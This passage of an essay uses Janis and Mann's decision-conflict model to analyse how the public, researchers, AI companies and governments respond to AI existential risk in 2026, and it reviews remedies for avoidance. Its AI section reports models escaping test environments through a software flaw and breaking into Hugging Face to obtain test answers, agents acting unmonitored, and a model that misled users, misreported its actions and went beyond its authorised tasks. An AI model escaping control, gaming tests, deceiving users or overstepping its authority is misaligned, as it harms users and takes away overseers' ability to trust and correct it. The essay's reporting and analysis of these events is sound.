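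*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. If warnings of extinction drove people into avoidance, we would expect their concern about catastrophe to fall or stay the same. The result matches the pooled research on health warnings, in which frightening messages didn't backfire.

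Longer exposure had a similar effect on a very different audience. At Harvard in March 2026, people answered the same questions before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. People who had known less about the subject tended to raise their estimates more (a correlation of −0.38).

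Nobody in the audience seems to have been avoiding the subject, but they had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and half of them put the chance of it at 50% or more. People like the bus driver who changed the station wouldn't have come. There was also no comparison group, and hearing a speaker argue for a high number may have temporarily raised their estimates.

Soares thinks campaigners have misjudged the public's reluctance. In his experience, people respond far better to frank talk about superintelligence than to warnings about substitute issues such as deepfakes, partly because they notice when someone is hiding what he thinks. He describes a dinner at which guests worried about terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of AI systems that improve themselves and wipe everyone out. One official's reply at a dinner about AI is weak evidence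 about voters. But if Soares is right that people notice insincerity, a warning that tested well in a survey could still fail in person if the campaigner doesn't much care about it.

### AI researchers

AI researchers have more at stake than the bus driver. A researcher who came to believe that her work was leading to catastrophe would have to continue it or give up her career, and she might dread both. Janis and Mann expect people in this kind of conflict to bolster if they have no hope of finding a better option, and her technical knowledge would help her do it well.

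*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. They might have avoided those ideas because they found them disturbing, or they might have thought the risk too small to be worth reading about.

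The survey also gave the experts articles about AI safety, which they generally liked, especially an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. After reading them, the experts were slightly more inclined to think that researchers should be concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. People who were defending themselves against the subject would probably have found more fault with the articles. But experts who couldn't bear the subject might never have filled in the survey.

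In the column *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, somebody in the field rejects warnings of extinction altogether. The writer says that these warnings have largely failed with the public, and is glad that "our community beat it back". A warning's truth doesn't depend on whether it persuades people, and satisfaction at its failure could be a way of not thinking about it, though a person who had studied the arguments and found them weak would be equally pleased. The writer also calls AI-enabled warfare alarming, and so doesn't play down every danger from AI.

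Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, began warning the public about it in 2023, decades into their careers. Hinton told The New York Times in May that year that he had once thought AI was 30 to 50 years or more from becoming smarter than people, but no longer did. Bengio told the BBC the same month that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop.

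By these accounts, both men had answered "no" to the model's first question because the danger seemed too far off to make their work risky. But people also bolster by treating a harm as remote, so the men's response to unwelcome news is better evidence of whether they were complacent or bolstering. When AI systems improved faster than Hinton had expected, he changed his forecast, left Google and spoke out, whereas a bolsterer would have explained the new systems away. He looks more like someone whose complacency gave way to evidence, like the couple who would have believed their neighbour about the broken levee. However, Hinton was 75 and had less to lose by changing his mind than a researcher of 40 with a laboratory to fund. Both men were also describing their past beliefs from memory, and someone who had talked himself into a comfortable forecast would remember having sincerely believed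 it.

Hinton also told the newspaper that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This plays down his responsibility, but he called it an excuse, and by the time he said it, it could no longer affect what he had done.

An earlier conversation is more useful because Hinton was still doing the research. In 2015 The New Yorker described him talking at a scientific meeting with a group that included Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Hinton said he didn't expect AI to match people before 2070 and had no hope that governments would use it well. When Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He had lost hope about one danger of his work and continued it, but he described the harm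 openly and didn't pretend his reasons were better than they were.

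## When do governments and AI companies avoid decisions about AI risk?

Hinton was deciding only whether to continue his own research, but the people who run governments and AI companies decide for many others. In July 2026 they had a new reason to decide soon. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two AI models that OpenAI was testing on computer-hacking problems used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test.

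Linking what governments and companies did next with a coping pattern again requires inference, here from public statements. These statements are poor evidence of whether leaders still hope to find a solution, because an executive who has given up has good reasons not to tell investors.

### Officials who see little danger

An official who thinks the danger is slight feels no distress to escape. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, gives reasons for this view. AI companies seemed to be getting smaller gains from making their models bigger. In a professional association's survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Nobody had shown that AI agents could do AI research even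 as well as an ordinary technician. Governments had limited resources, and AI was already causing other harms. Brookings concluded that governments would have to face the danger eventually but had plenty of time.

In the model, an official who accepts this answers "no" to the first question. He may be wrong, but he isn't avoiding the decision. Meta, which develops AI, gives money to Brookings, but that doesn't make the reasons bad.

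Part of the case for doubting the danger of AI has since gone out of date. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Someone who doubted the danger in 2025 because AI couldn't do AI research has reason to look again. He may still doubt it, since Amodei sells AI and benefits when people think it is powerful. An official who keeps repeating the 2025 evidence may be avoiding the subject or may not have kept up.

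Many officials may not know enough to have a view. The head of a think tank that briefs policymakers in Europe and at international bodies estimated in 2026 that at least a third of the officials they had met at international forums lacked even a basic grasp of the risks. They also think that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's aide, who has twenty other priorities, achieves almost nothing. This evidence is first-hand, but the think tank head admits to having a stake in the matter, because their organisation does this kind of briefing and they want more people to do it.

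If they are right, much of the inaction happens before the model's first question. Lindell and Perry would say that the officials haven't yet received or understood the warning. Sometimes the people who could warn them choose not to. According to the same person, about ten campaign groups named no specific risk, not even hacking, in a joint submission to an international consultation, although most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. They were afraid that officials would stop reading at the first risk they didn't believe in. Leaving out the risks may have been good tactics, but an official who did nothing about loss of control after reading the submission wasn't ignoring a warning.

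### "If we stop, others will"

The leaders of AI companies know about the warnings, and several have repeated them. If they carry on, they may build something nobody can control, but if they stop, they may ruin their own company while a less careful rival builds it anyway. Carrying on can easily seem the less bad option, and the usual defence is that others will build the technology if they don't.

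Anthropic changed its safety rules along these lines in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. The new version dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

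The argument can be correct. Suppose a company's leaders estimate the chance of a catastrophe as follows, with invented numbers.

| | Rivals carry on | Rivals slow down too |
|---|---|---|
| **The company carries on** | 20% | 16% |
| **The company slows down** | 21% | 8% |

If the rivals will carry on whatever happens, the company makes the world slightly safer by carrying on too, perhaps because it can share its safety research and set an example. But everybody would be much safer if all the companies slowed down, and "if we stop, others will" is no reason to stop looking for a way to arrange that. If a serious attempt had a 10% chance of success, it would lower the expected risk by

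0.1 × (20 − 8) = 1.2 percentage points

which is more than the one point the company gains by not stopping alone. It can also do both, carrying on while it tries to get an agreement. Leaders who are bolstering would use the argument to end the discussion. Vigilant leaders would see it as a description of the problem they have to solve.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is an attempt to solve this problem. By 29 July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They accept that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical or political tools to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on his signature that "no individual actor is willing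 to stop unilaterally", and concluded that they must coordinate.

The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. In Janis and Mann's model, the letter gives people a reason to think a better option might exist, though the signatories disagreed about how good that option was. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools for slowing down should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately controlling the pace of AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis, which in the model's terms is a preference for vigilance over hypervigilance.

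In his September essay, Amodei tried to make the option more credible by saying what people would do with the extra time. He writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave. Current models can teach them a great deal, so he thinks that even another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

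- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

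This proposal is close to what a despairing company needs, according to the model. It is also modest, because Amodei says it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

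A solution can be infeasible without being undesirable, but someone who has given up on it may be tempted to decide that he never wanted it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. If he would, a pause is only infeasible, and it is worth looking for ways to make it feasible. If he wouldn't, his objection has little to do with what rivals might do. Until he answers, readers can't tell how much his conclusion depends on the argument that others will go ahead anyway.

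Anthropic shows some signs of defensive delay but not others. When it dropped its pledge in February, the company gave up a trigger it had set in advance. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't say what would convince him, and thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find out. Amodei does acknowledge unwelcome news, however. He writes that every leading AI company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and he mentions similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. The company has also kept looking for ways to slow down with others. The search may be less open than Amodei promised, since thezvi says evaluators haven't received full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

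### Deadlines that move

Procrastination is easier when a deadline can move. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Many of those duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The EU's postponement of some of its AI rules is weak evidence of defensive delay. The EU set new dates when it dropped the old ones. Its main reason, which anyone can check, was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Companies had also asked for more time, so commercial pressure could explain the delay without any avoidance. The postponed duties also have little to do with AI escaping human control, and separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose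 models started to apply in August 2025. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the EU moves the dates again, the evidence of procrastination will be much stronger.

In the United States, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies set deadlines about two months later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have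 a board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

People who wanted to put the subject off would hardly have set dates within about two months. The dates also fit one of the few public forecasts precise enough to compare them with. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. Six months from then is the middle of March 2027, so the companies would have about six weeks to spare. That is very little time if the auditors find a serious problem in January, and the companies would have no time left if they missed their dates.

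Congress has no comparable deadline for a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that on the day of the accord, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, but that legislative deadline covers only wording. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei responds to slow lawmaking by saying that companies should set standards together in the meantime. This is sensible as long as it doesn't make the law seem less urgent. The accord's signatories said only that turning its steps into law might make sense later, as AI develops. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces much of the text, gives no date or event that would determine when.

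### Companies and governments that hand over the decision

The employees who signed the July letter addressed it to the US government. In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI says it hopes to contribute to government-led work on controlling the pace of AI. Two months later, the government gave much of the responsibility back to the companies. The accord begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and Trump said the companies should police themselves.

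Under the accord, each company monitors its own models for dangerous abilities and hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. However, Business Standard points out that the government hasn't appointed a common auditor or specified how to test the models. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* summarises a report which argues that, until officials can assess advanced AI for themselves, they will depend on the companies' assurances.

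AI companies and the government resemble the head teacher and the buildings officer who each think the other is dealing with the roof. The companies know the most about their models but have no power over their rivals. The government could ask Congress for that power, but it knows much less about the models. Delegation is reasonable only if someone with both the authority and the information accepts the decision, and so far nobody has.

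The companies have a good reason for asking, though. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly could break competition law, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. A company that asks the government to set a common limit is giving the decision to the only body that can make it. Only Congress can pass a law, so a voluntary accord may have been the most the president could get quickly. That can't be the whole explanation, because Trump also rejected the idea of a slowdown. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

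A company's actions while it waits for the government can help show whether it needs the government's help or is passing the buck. Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators before any law required it, and OpenAI said it would do the same. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but thought that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could choose not to release what they developed. Withholding a model would protect the public from people who might misuse it, but not from the model escaping during testing, as OpenAI's did.

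Buck-passers also want to avoid blame. In the November essay, which thezvi quotes at length, Amodei writes that obeying a new AI law shouldn't protect companies from being sued for harm they carelessly cause. He also says states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas, and that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Someone trying to avoid responsibility would have asked for the opposite. But these requests place no burden on Anthropic until Congress passes a law, so its lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence.

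### What the companies and countries have at stake

Janis and Mann expected decisions to be more stressful for people firmly committed to their present course. AI companies are measurably committed to theirs. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, has had two consecutive profitable quarters and talks of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its work. The companies' leaders called for slower AI development while seeking money from investors to speed it up.

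Commercial interest explains a lot of this more simply than defensive avoidance does. An executive can understand the danger and decide that the money is worth it, just as Nixon may have put votes ahead of dealing with a fuel shortage. Commercial interest could even explain the calls to slow down. Karpf thinks that Anthropic is winning the race, and the company in front loses least if everyone slows down together. Amodei writes that a coordinated approach would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but doesn't want the companies to police themselves.

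One could separate the motives by asking whether Anthropic would accept a limit that let its rivals catch up. In November, Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. thezvi, who has followed the company's choices, thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

Commitment can also affect what people believe. Amodei writes that before founding Anthropic he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. This is a convenient belief for someone who has worked on AI for twelve years and started a company based on it, and thezvi complains that he asserts it more than he argues for it. Convenient beliefs can still be true, though, and this one didn't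 stop him from deciding in 2026 that his industry was moving too fast, whereas a bolsterer would have found reasons to think the current speed was fine.

Governments have their own commitments. In his remark about winning, Trump treats AI as a contest between countries. According to Alberto, China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Each government can tell itself that if it slows down, the other won't. The table of risks therefore applies to the two countries as well as to companies. Neither leader has to be distressed to think this way, since a president who believes that losing the race is the greatest danger may sincerely see carrying on as the safe course.

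Even so, the two governments haven't stopped looking for something better. IANS reports that they resumed official talks on AI in May 2026, their first since 2024. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel is better evidence that they're still looking, because it will carry unwelcome news if officials use it, while the dialogue could just as easily be a way to look busy.

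### Were OpenAI's pauses careful or panicked?

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company changing course in response to bad news. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. In September another of its research models got limited internet access, this time through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access, and resumed training on 1 October.

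A company that was trying to avoid the threat would not have paid to find out how bad it was. OpenAI had also let two outside AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let AI agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

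The pauses are harder to classify as vigilant or hypervigilant. The second escape came only about a month after the first pause began, which might mean that OpenAI's first repairs were hasty, or that the problem is very hard. The September pause lasted less than two weeks. A short pause can be enough if people know what to look for, and hypervigilant people don't usually test a solution before adopting it. But METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs, so outsiders mostly have the company's word that they worked. It would help to know whether OpenAI set conditions in advance for resuming training, or resumed when people felt better.

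OpenAI then confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model misled users more than its predecessor had, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off. Ray (2026) quotes the company's explanation in the title of *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

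This looks like vigilance, because the company tested the model, got a result it didn't want and acted on it. But it also had other reasons to hold back. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Releasing a deceptive model that week would have brought bad publicity. OpenAI had reasons to go ahead too, since its annual developer conference was about to start and Anthropic launched a new model on the same day. A company thinking only about the next quarter might have gone either way.

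OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further for later versions, so it has only postponed the product. Unlike a defensive postponer, it has a head of safety who will answer for the decision and a standard that the next version has to meet. Outsiders don't know exactly what that standard is, but if OpenAI releases a next version that deceives users about as often as GPT-6.1 Astra did, it will have lowered the standard.

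## What has been shown to turn avoidance into careful deliberation?

People who are avoiding a decision seldom look for flaws in their own reasoning unprompted, and Janis and Mann proposed several ways to help. A counsellor can ask them to fill in a table of gains and losses, read their own excuses back to them, have them act out the harm they are ignoring, or tell them in advance what may go wrong. Mann and his colleagues later built a school course on the same theory, and Janis wrote a list of precautions for groups.

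In his 1980 review, Aldag complained that Janis and Mann had found little evidence for their remedies. Researchers have since tested some of these remedies, often on people who smoke, drink or go to the gym. They usually measured whether people changed a habit, which is easier to record than whether someone who had given up on finding a better option started looking again.

### The balance sheet

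Janis and Mann's balance sheet is a table in which a person lists the gains and losses she expects from each option. Its four headings are practical effects on herself, practical effects on people who matter to her, what those people would think of her, and what she would think of herself. The last two matter because fear of shame or disapproval can sway a decision without anyone mentioning it.

The head teacher with the weak roof might fill it in like this.

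| | Keep the hall open | Close the hall |
|---|---|---|
| **Effects on her** | Term starts normally, but she could face a court case if the roof fell | She can sleep, but she has weeks of rearranging to do |
| **Effects on others** | Lunch and exams go ahead, but pupils could die | Nobody is under the roof, but 600 pupils have nowhere to eat or sit exams |
| **What others would think** | Parents are content until they see the surveyor's letter | Parents complain about the disruption, and the union approves |
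| **What she would think of herself** | Proud of keeping the school running, ashamed of hiding the letter | Honest, but perhaps too easily frightened |

Until now she has thought mostly about exam results. With the other entries in front of her, she finds it harder to forget the pupils under the roof. She also notices that the exams don't start until May, so she has months to find an exam hall. This week she only needs somewhere for 600 pupils to eat, and they could do that in their classrooms. Splitting one big loss into two smaller ones has given her a better option than either of those she started with.

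That is the best case. She could also write "some plaster might fall" in the box about the pupils, and the table would look just as thorough.

Mann tested the balance sheet in 1972 with students applying to college, and Hoyt and Janis tested it in 1975 with women in an exercise class. Both trials favoured it. In *Maintaining Attendance at a Fitness Center*, Nigg, Courneya and Estabrooks (1997) randomly assigned members of a university gym to three groups. They telephoned two groups, had one complete a balance sheet about exercising at the gym and the other complete one about smoking, and did not call the third. They secretly recorded attendance for four weeks before the calls and eight weeks after. Attendance held steady in the group that completed the exercise balance sheet and fell in the other two.

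The smoking sheet is a good control because it rules out the phone call itself as the cause. But people who join a gym have already decided to exercise, so the balance sheet helped them stick to a choice, while the head teacher hasn't yet made one.

In *Motivational interviewing and the decisional balance procedure for cessation induction in smokers*, Krigel, Grobe and colleagues (2017) studied people closer to her position, 82 college smokers who had no intention of quitting. Each had one counselling session. Half talked through the pros and cons, as in a balance sheet, and the rest learned about the health side of quitting. Afterwards, the balance-sheet group rated the advantages of smoking more highly than before and the other group rated them lower, a difference of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5, 95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.0). Both groups smoked less and made more attempts to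 quit, with no significant difference between them.

A counsellor who asks a contented smoker what he likes about cigarettes may prompt him to think of new reasons for liking them. In the same trial, smokers who came to see more drawbacks in smoking did better at quitting, as did those who got on well with their counsellor.

Results with heavy drinkers are mixed. Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, review several trials at American colleges. In one, 131 students with alcohol problems discussed the pros and cons for half an hour, wrote them down, or only answered the researchers' questions. Two weeks and six months later, the three groups were drinking about the same amount. In another, researchers added a balance sheet to a counselling session. After a month, students who had the ordinary session had improved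 more than students without counselling, but those whose session included the balance sheet hadn't clearly done so.

Pooled analyses conflict too. One analysis of 62 studies found slightly fewer alcohol problems in the short term when counselling included a balance sheet (p = 0.05). A later one found that seven interventions with a balance sheet reduced drinking less than 26 others (p = 0.04). Such comparisons are weak evidence because the interventions with a balance sheet may also have differed in other ways.

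Gaume and colleagues also report that Miller and Rose advise counsellors not to use the balance sheet with people who feel torn if the aim is to get them to change, and to draw out only their reasons for changing instead.

That advice makes sense for a counsellor who wants a drinker to drink less. But Janis and Mann wanted people to decide carefully, and a smoker who honestly lists the pleasures and dangers and then smokes anyway has met several of their criteria for vigilance. So the trials are evidence against the balance sheet as a means of persuasion, but little evidence of whether it improves deliberation. They do suggest a risk, because people who have been bolstering already have a stock of advantages in mind, and filling in the balance sheet gives them a chance to rehearse it.

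### Excuses and role-play

In 1974, Reed and Janis tested a more direct way to counter bolstering. An interviewer presented smokers with common excuses for smoking, such as that nobody had proved it caused cancer, asked which ones they used, and then rebutted those excuses. Reed and Janis reported that this lowered smokers' resistance to health warnings.

Smokers seem to need such excuses. In *Cognitive dissonance in tobacco smokers*, a survey of 186 people, smokers knew as much about the effects of smoking as non-smokers and ex-smokers did, but agreed with more rationalisations. They rated their own risk of lung cancer higher than the other two groups rated theirs, but lower than the average Australian smoker's. If they already know the facts, another leaflet probably won't help much. But a survey can't show that answering people's excuses gets them to stop smoking, and smokers may pick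 up the excuses because they smoke.

Janis and Mann's other remedy for smokers was emotional role-playing, which they tested in 1965. Smokers played a patient whose doctor had just told them they had lung cancer, while a comparison group only listened to a tape. The role-players cut down by an average of 10.5 cigarettes a day and the listeners by 4.8. Janis and Mann didn't say how many people quit.

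The effect may not last or reach everyone. In another role-playing experiment, 44 men played either a doctor or a patient deciding whether to have an operation. Five days later, nine of them were smoking at least eight fewer cigarettes a day. Four months later, seven were, but only three of them were from the original nine. Anxiety predicted what the men said they would do but not what they did. The men who cut down all tended to believe that their lives depended on their own actions, which is roughly what Janis and Mann would expect, though the numbers are very small.

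Answering excuses and acting out a diagnosis both address the model's first question by making the danger of carrying on feel more real. This can help smokers because they know they could quit. If the head teacher acted out a phone call to an injured pupil's parents with no idea where else 600 children could eat, she would get a strong warning but no alternative, and the model predicts that she would avoid the subject even more.

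Early successes like these also need repeating. Klemperer, Hughes and colleagues' first trial had suggested that brief motivational help, or help with cutting down, led smokers who weren't ready to quit to make more attempts and succeed more often. Their later trial with 560 smokers didn't reproduce either result (*A Mediation Analysis of Motivational, Reduction, and Usual Care Interventions for Smokers*, 2017).

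### Hearing about the setbacks first

Janis described emotional inoculation for air raids and surgery, and it was later used to help people with decisions in general. Just before or after someone makes a choice, an adviser describes the losses she should expect and helps her work out how she will cope. A head teacher who has closed a hall is less likely to reopen it after parents complain if she knew they would and had a reply ready.

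Like Jacobsen's results, another study of surgery patients gives reason for caution about this remedy. In 1975 Langer, Janis and Wolfer compared two kinds of preparation among 60 surgical patients. Patients who learned to calm themselves and to think about the better side of being in hospital asked for fewer sedatives and painkillers. Telling patients what to expect, with some reassurance, made no clear difference.

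Thinking about the positive side of an operation is close to bolstering, but it does little harm after a patient has chosen carefully. This kind of preparation may also help before a choice, because the model's second question is whether changing is dangerous, and people are less frightened of a loss they know how to handle. Preparation can't help a person who has no option worth preparing for.

### Teaching decision making in schools

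In *Effectiveness of the GOFER course in decision making for high school students*, Mann, Harmoni and colleagues (1988) tried to teach students careful deliberation before they needed it. GOFER stands for goals, options, facts, effects and review. A fifteen-year-old choosing her school subjects would say what she wants from them, list the combinations her school offers, find out which ones her preferred universities accept, imagine a year of each, and go over all of it again before handing in the form. These steps cover most of Janis and Mann's criteria for vigilance.

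Mann and colleagues compared pupils who took the course with pupils who didn't, in one study of 12-year-olds and another of 15-year-olds. In both, the trained pupils thought better of themselves as decision makers and reported better habits. The trained 12-year-olds also knew more about decision strategies than the untrained ones. The researchers concluded that their evaluation "fell short of an ideal test".

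Pupils' ratings of their own habits may not show whether a course on responsible decisions changed those habits. UBC Sauder's *Flinders Adolescent Decision Making Questionnaire* describes the measure as 30 statements that pupils rate from 0 ("not at all true of me") to 3. One scale, which Mann's team called "Cop Out", includes "I don't like to take responsibility for making decisions." A pupil who has just taken the course knows which answer the teacher hopes to see, so her rating may reflect either a real change or what she learned to say. Watching how she chooses her subjects a year later would be a better test.

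In *Teaching decision making in schools*, Drent and Frydenberg (1995) followed one Australian school for three years as it adapted a decision-making programme. They report encouraging findings about teaching methods, pupils at risk and the involvement of parents. Their report can help other teachers run a course, but because it covers a single school, it can't show how much of the improvement the course caused.

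Of these remedies, GOFER comes closest to addressing buck-passing, since it treats the decision as the pupil's own. It is less clear whether GOFER gives pupils more hope of finding a better option. Pupils who have practised listing options may be slower to conclude that there are only two, but their ratings of their usual habits can't show whether this happens when the choice is frightening.

### Precautions for groups

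A careful individual can still sit on a council that nobody dares to contradict. Janis therefore recommended nine precautions against groupthink, which Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, lists. Three of them are easy to picture in the council that wants to keep the school hall open:

- At every meeting, one or more members act as devil's advocate and argue against the favoured option. A councillor with that job would have to ask whether the surveyors had sent anything else, and the official might take the second letter out of her bag.
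- From time to time the group invites outside experts to challenge its members. An engineer from another county may know how to prop up the roof by Friday.
- After reaching a decision, and before announcing it, the group holds a second-chance meeting to reconsider. A councillor who has lain awake since Monday can say so.

Outside experts are the most likely to restore hope, because they may know of an option that the group has not heard of. A second-chance meeting gives people more time, but it will do little for a group that has despaired and learned nothing new since the last meeting. A devil's advocate mainly helps members who are privately worried and afraid to speak, but he is less effective because everyone knows the leader told him to object.

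Rose counted fifteen experiments on groupthink, most of which tested its causes, and recommended that researchers pay more attention to precautions against it. In a typical experiment, groups of three to six people, often students, had 20 to 40 minutes to make a decision. The results support the precautions only indirectly. Flowers, with 40 groups, and Leana, with 52, found that groups discussed more or produced more options when the leader was open or didn't push a preference. Moorhead and Montanari studied 45 teams and found that isolation from outsiders made decisions worse, which is some support for inviting experts.

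Other experiments were less favourable. Callaway found that dominant members improved their groups' decisions. Park ran the most ambitious test, with 64 teams of four, and confirmed only two of 23 predictions. The teams had little to fear because their decisions had no real consequences.

The best-supported precaution is for leaders to keep their preferences to themselves at the start, which agrees with the research on how presidents handled crises. But a leader's impartiality can't provide a practical option that doesn't exist, such as an empty sports hall.

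### What might restore hope

Most of these remedies make the danger clearer, help people weigh their options better or make it easier to disagree. Few restore people's hope of finding a better option, although the model treats the loss of that hope as the cause of avoidance.

Two other parts of counselling come closer. Gaume and colleagues describe offering drinkers several ways to change, and helping them write a plan, as promising but in need of more study. A drinker who can't face giving up alcohol for good may manage three dry days a week. This fits the evidence that health warnings work better when they include a remedy people think they can carry out. It doesn't prove the point about hope, because having more options may help simply by including an easier one.

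The best evidence on buck-passing still comes from McAllister, Mitchell and Beach's experiments on accountability. Janis and Mann recommend giving people who panic either more time or a smaller decision that fits the time they have.

### A briefing on AI risk

None of these trials concerned AI, so what follows is inference. Suppose an adviser has an hour with a minister who must decide whether companies should let outsiders test their most capable AI models before release. Officials usually give the subject less time than that.

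The adviser would first find out where the minister's reasoning has stopped, because the right remedy depends on it. Does she think the danger is slight? Does she see any option between doing nothing and halting AI development? Does she think it is too late to act, or that acting is somebody else's job? He would also ask what news would change her mind, and write down the answer so that they can both go back to it.

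If she doubts the danger, he would start with that doubt. He could describe the break-in at Hugging Face, keep what happened apart from forecasts, and tell her where researchers disagree. He might have her act out the first phone call after a worse incident. But the smokers in the role-playing experiments had a remedy, so he should do this only if he will then discuss what she could do.

He would spend most of the hour on the options. Besides compulsory testing, they might include requiring companies to report incidents, or giving outside evaluators the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. For each one, he would tell her who has tried it, what it costs and how it could fail. If he knows of no option he believes in, he should say so and propose a search with a budget and a date. If an official finds out that an adviser exaggerated a remedy, she has a good excuse to ignore the next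 warning.

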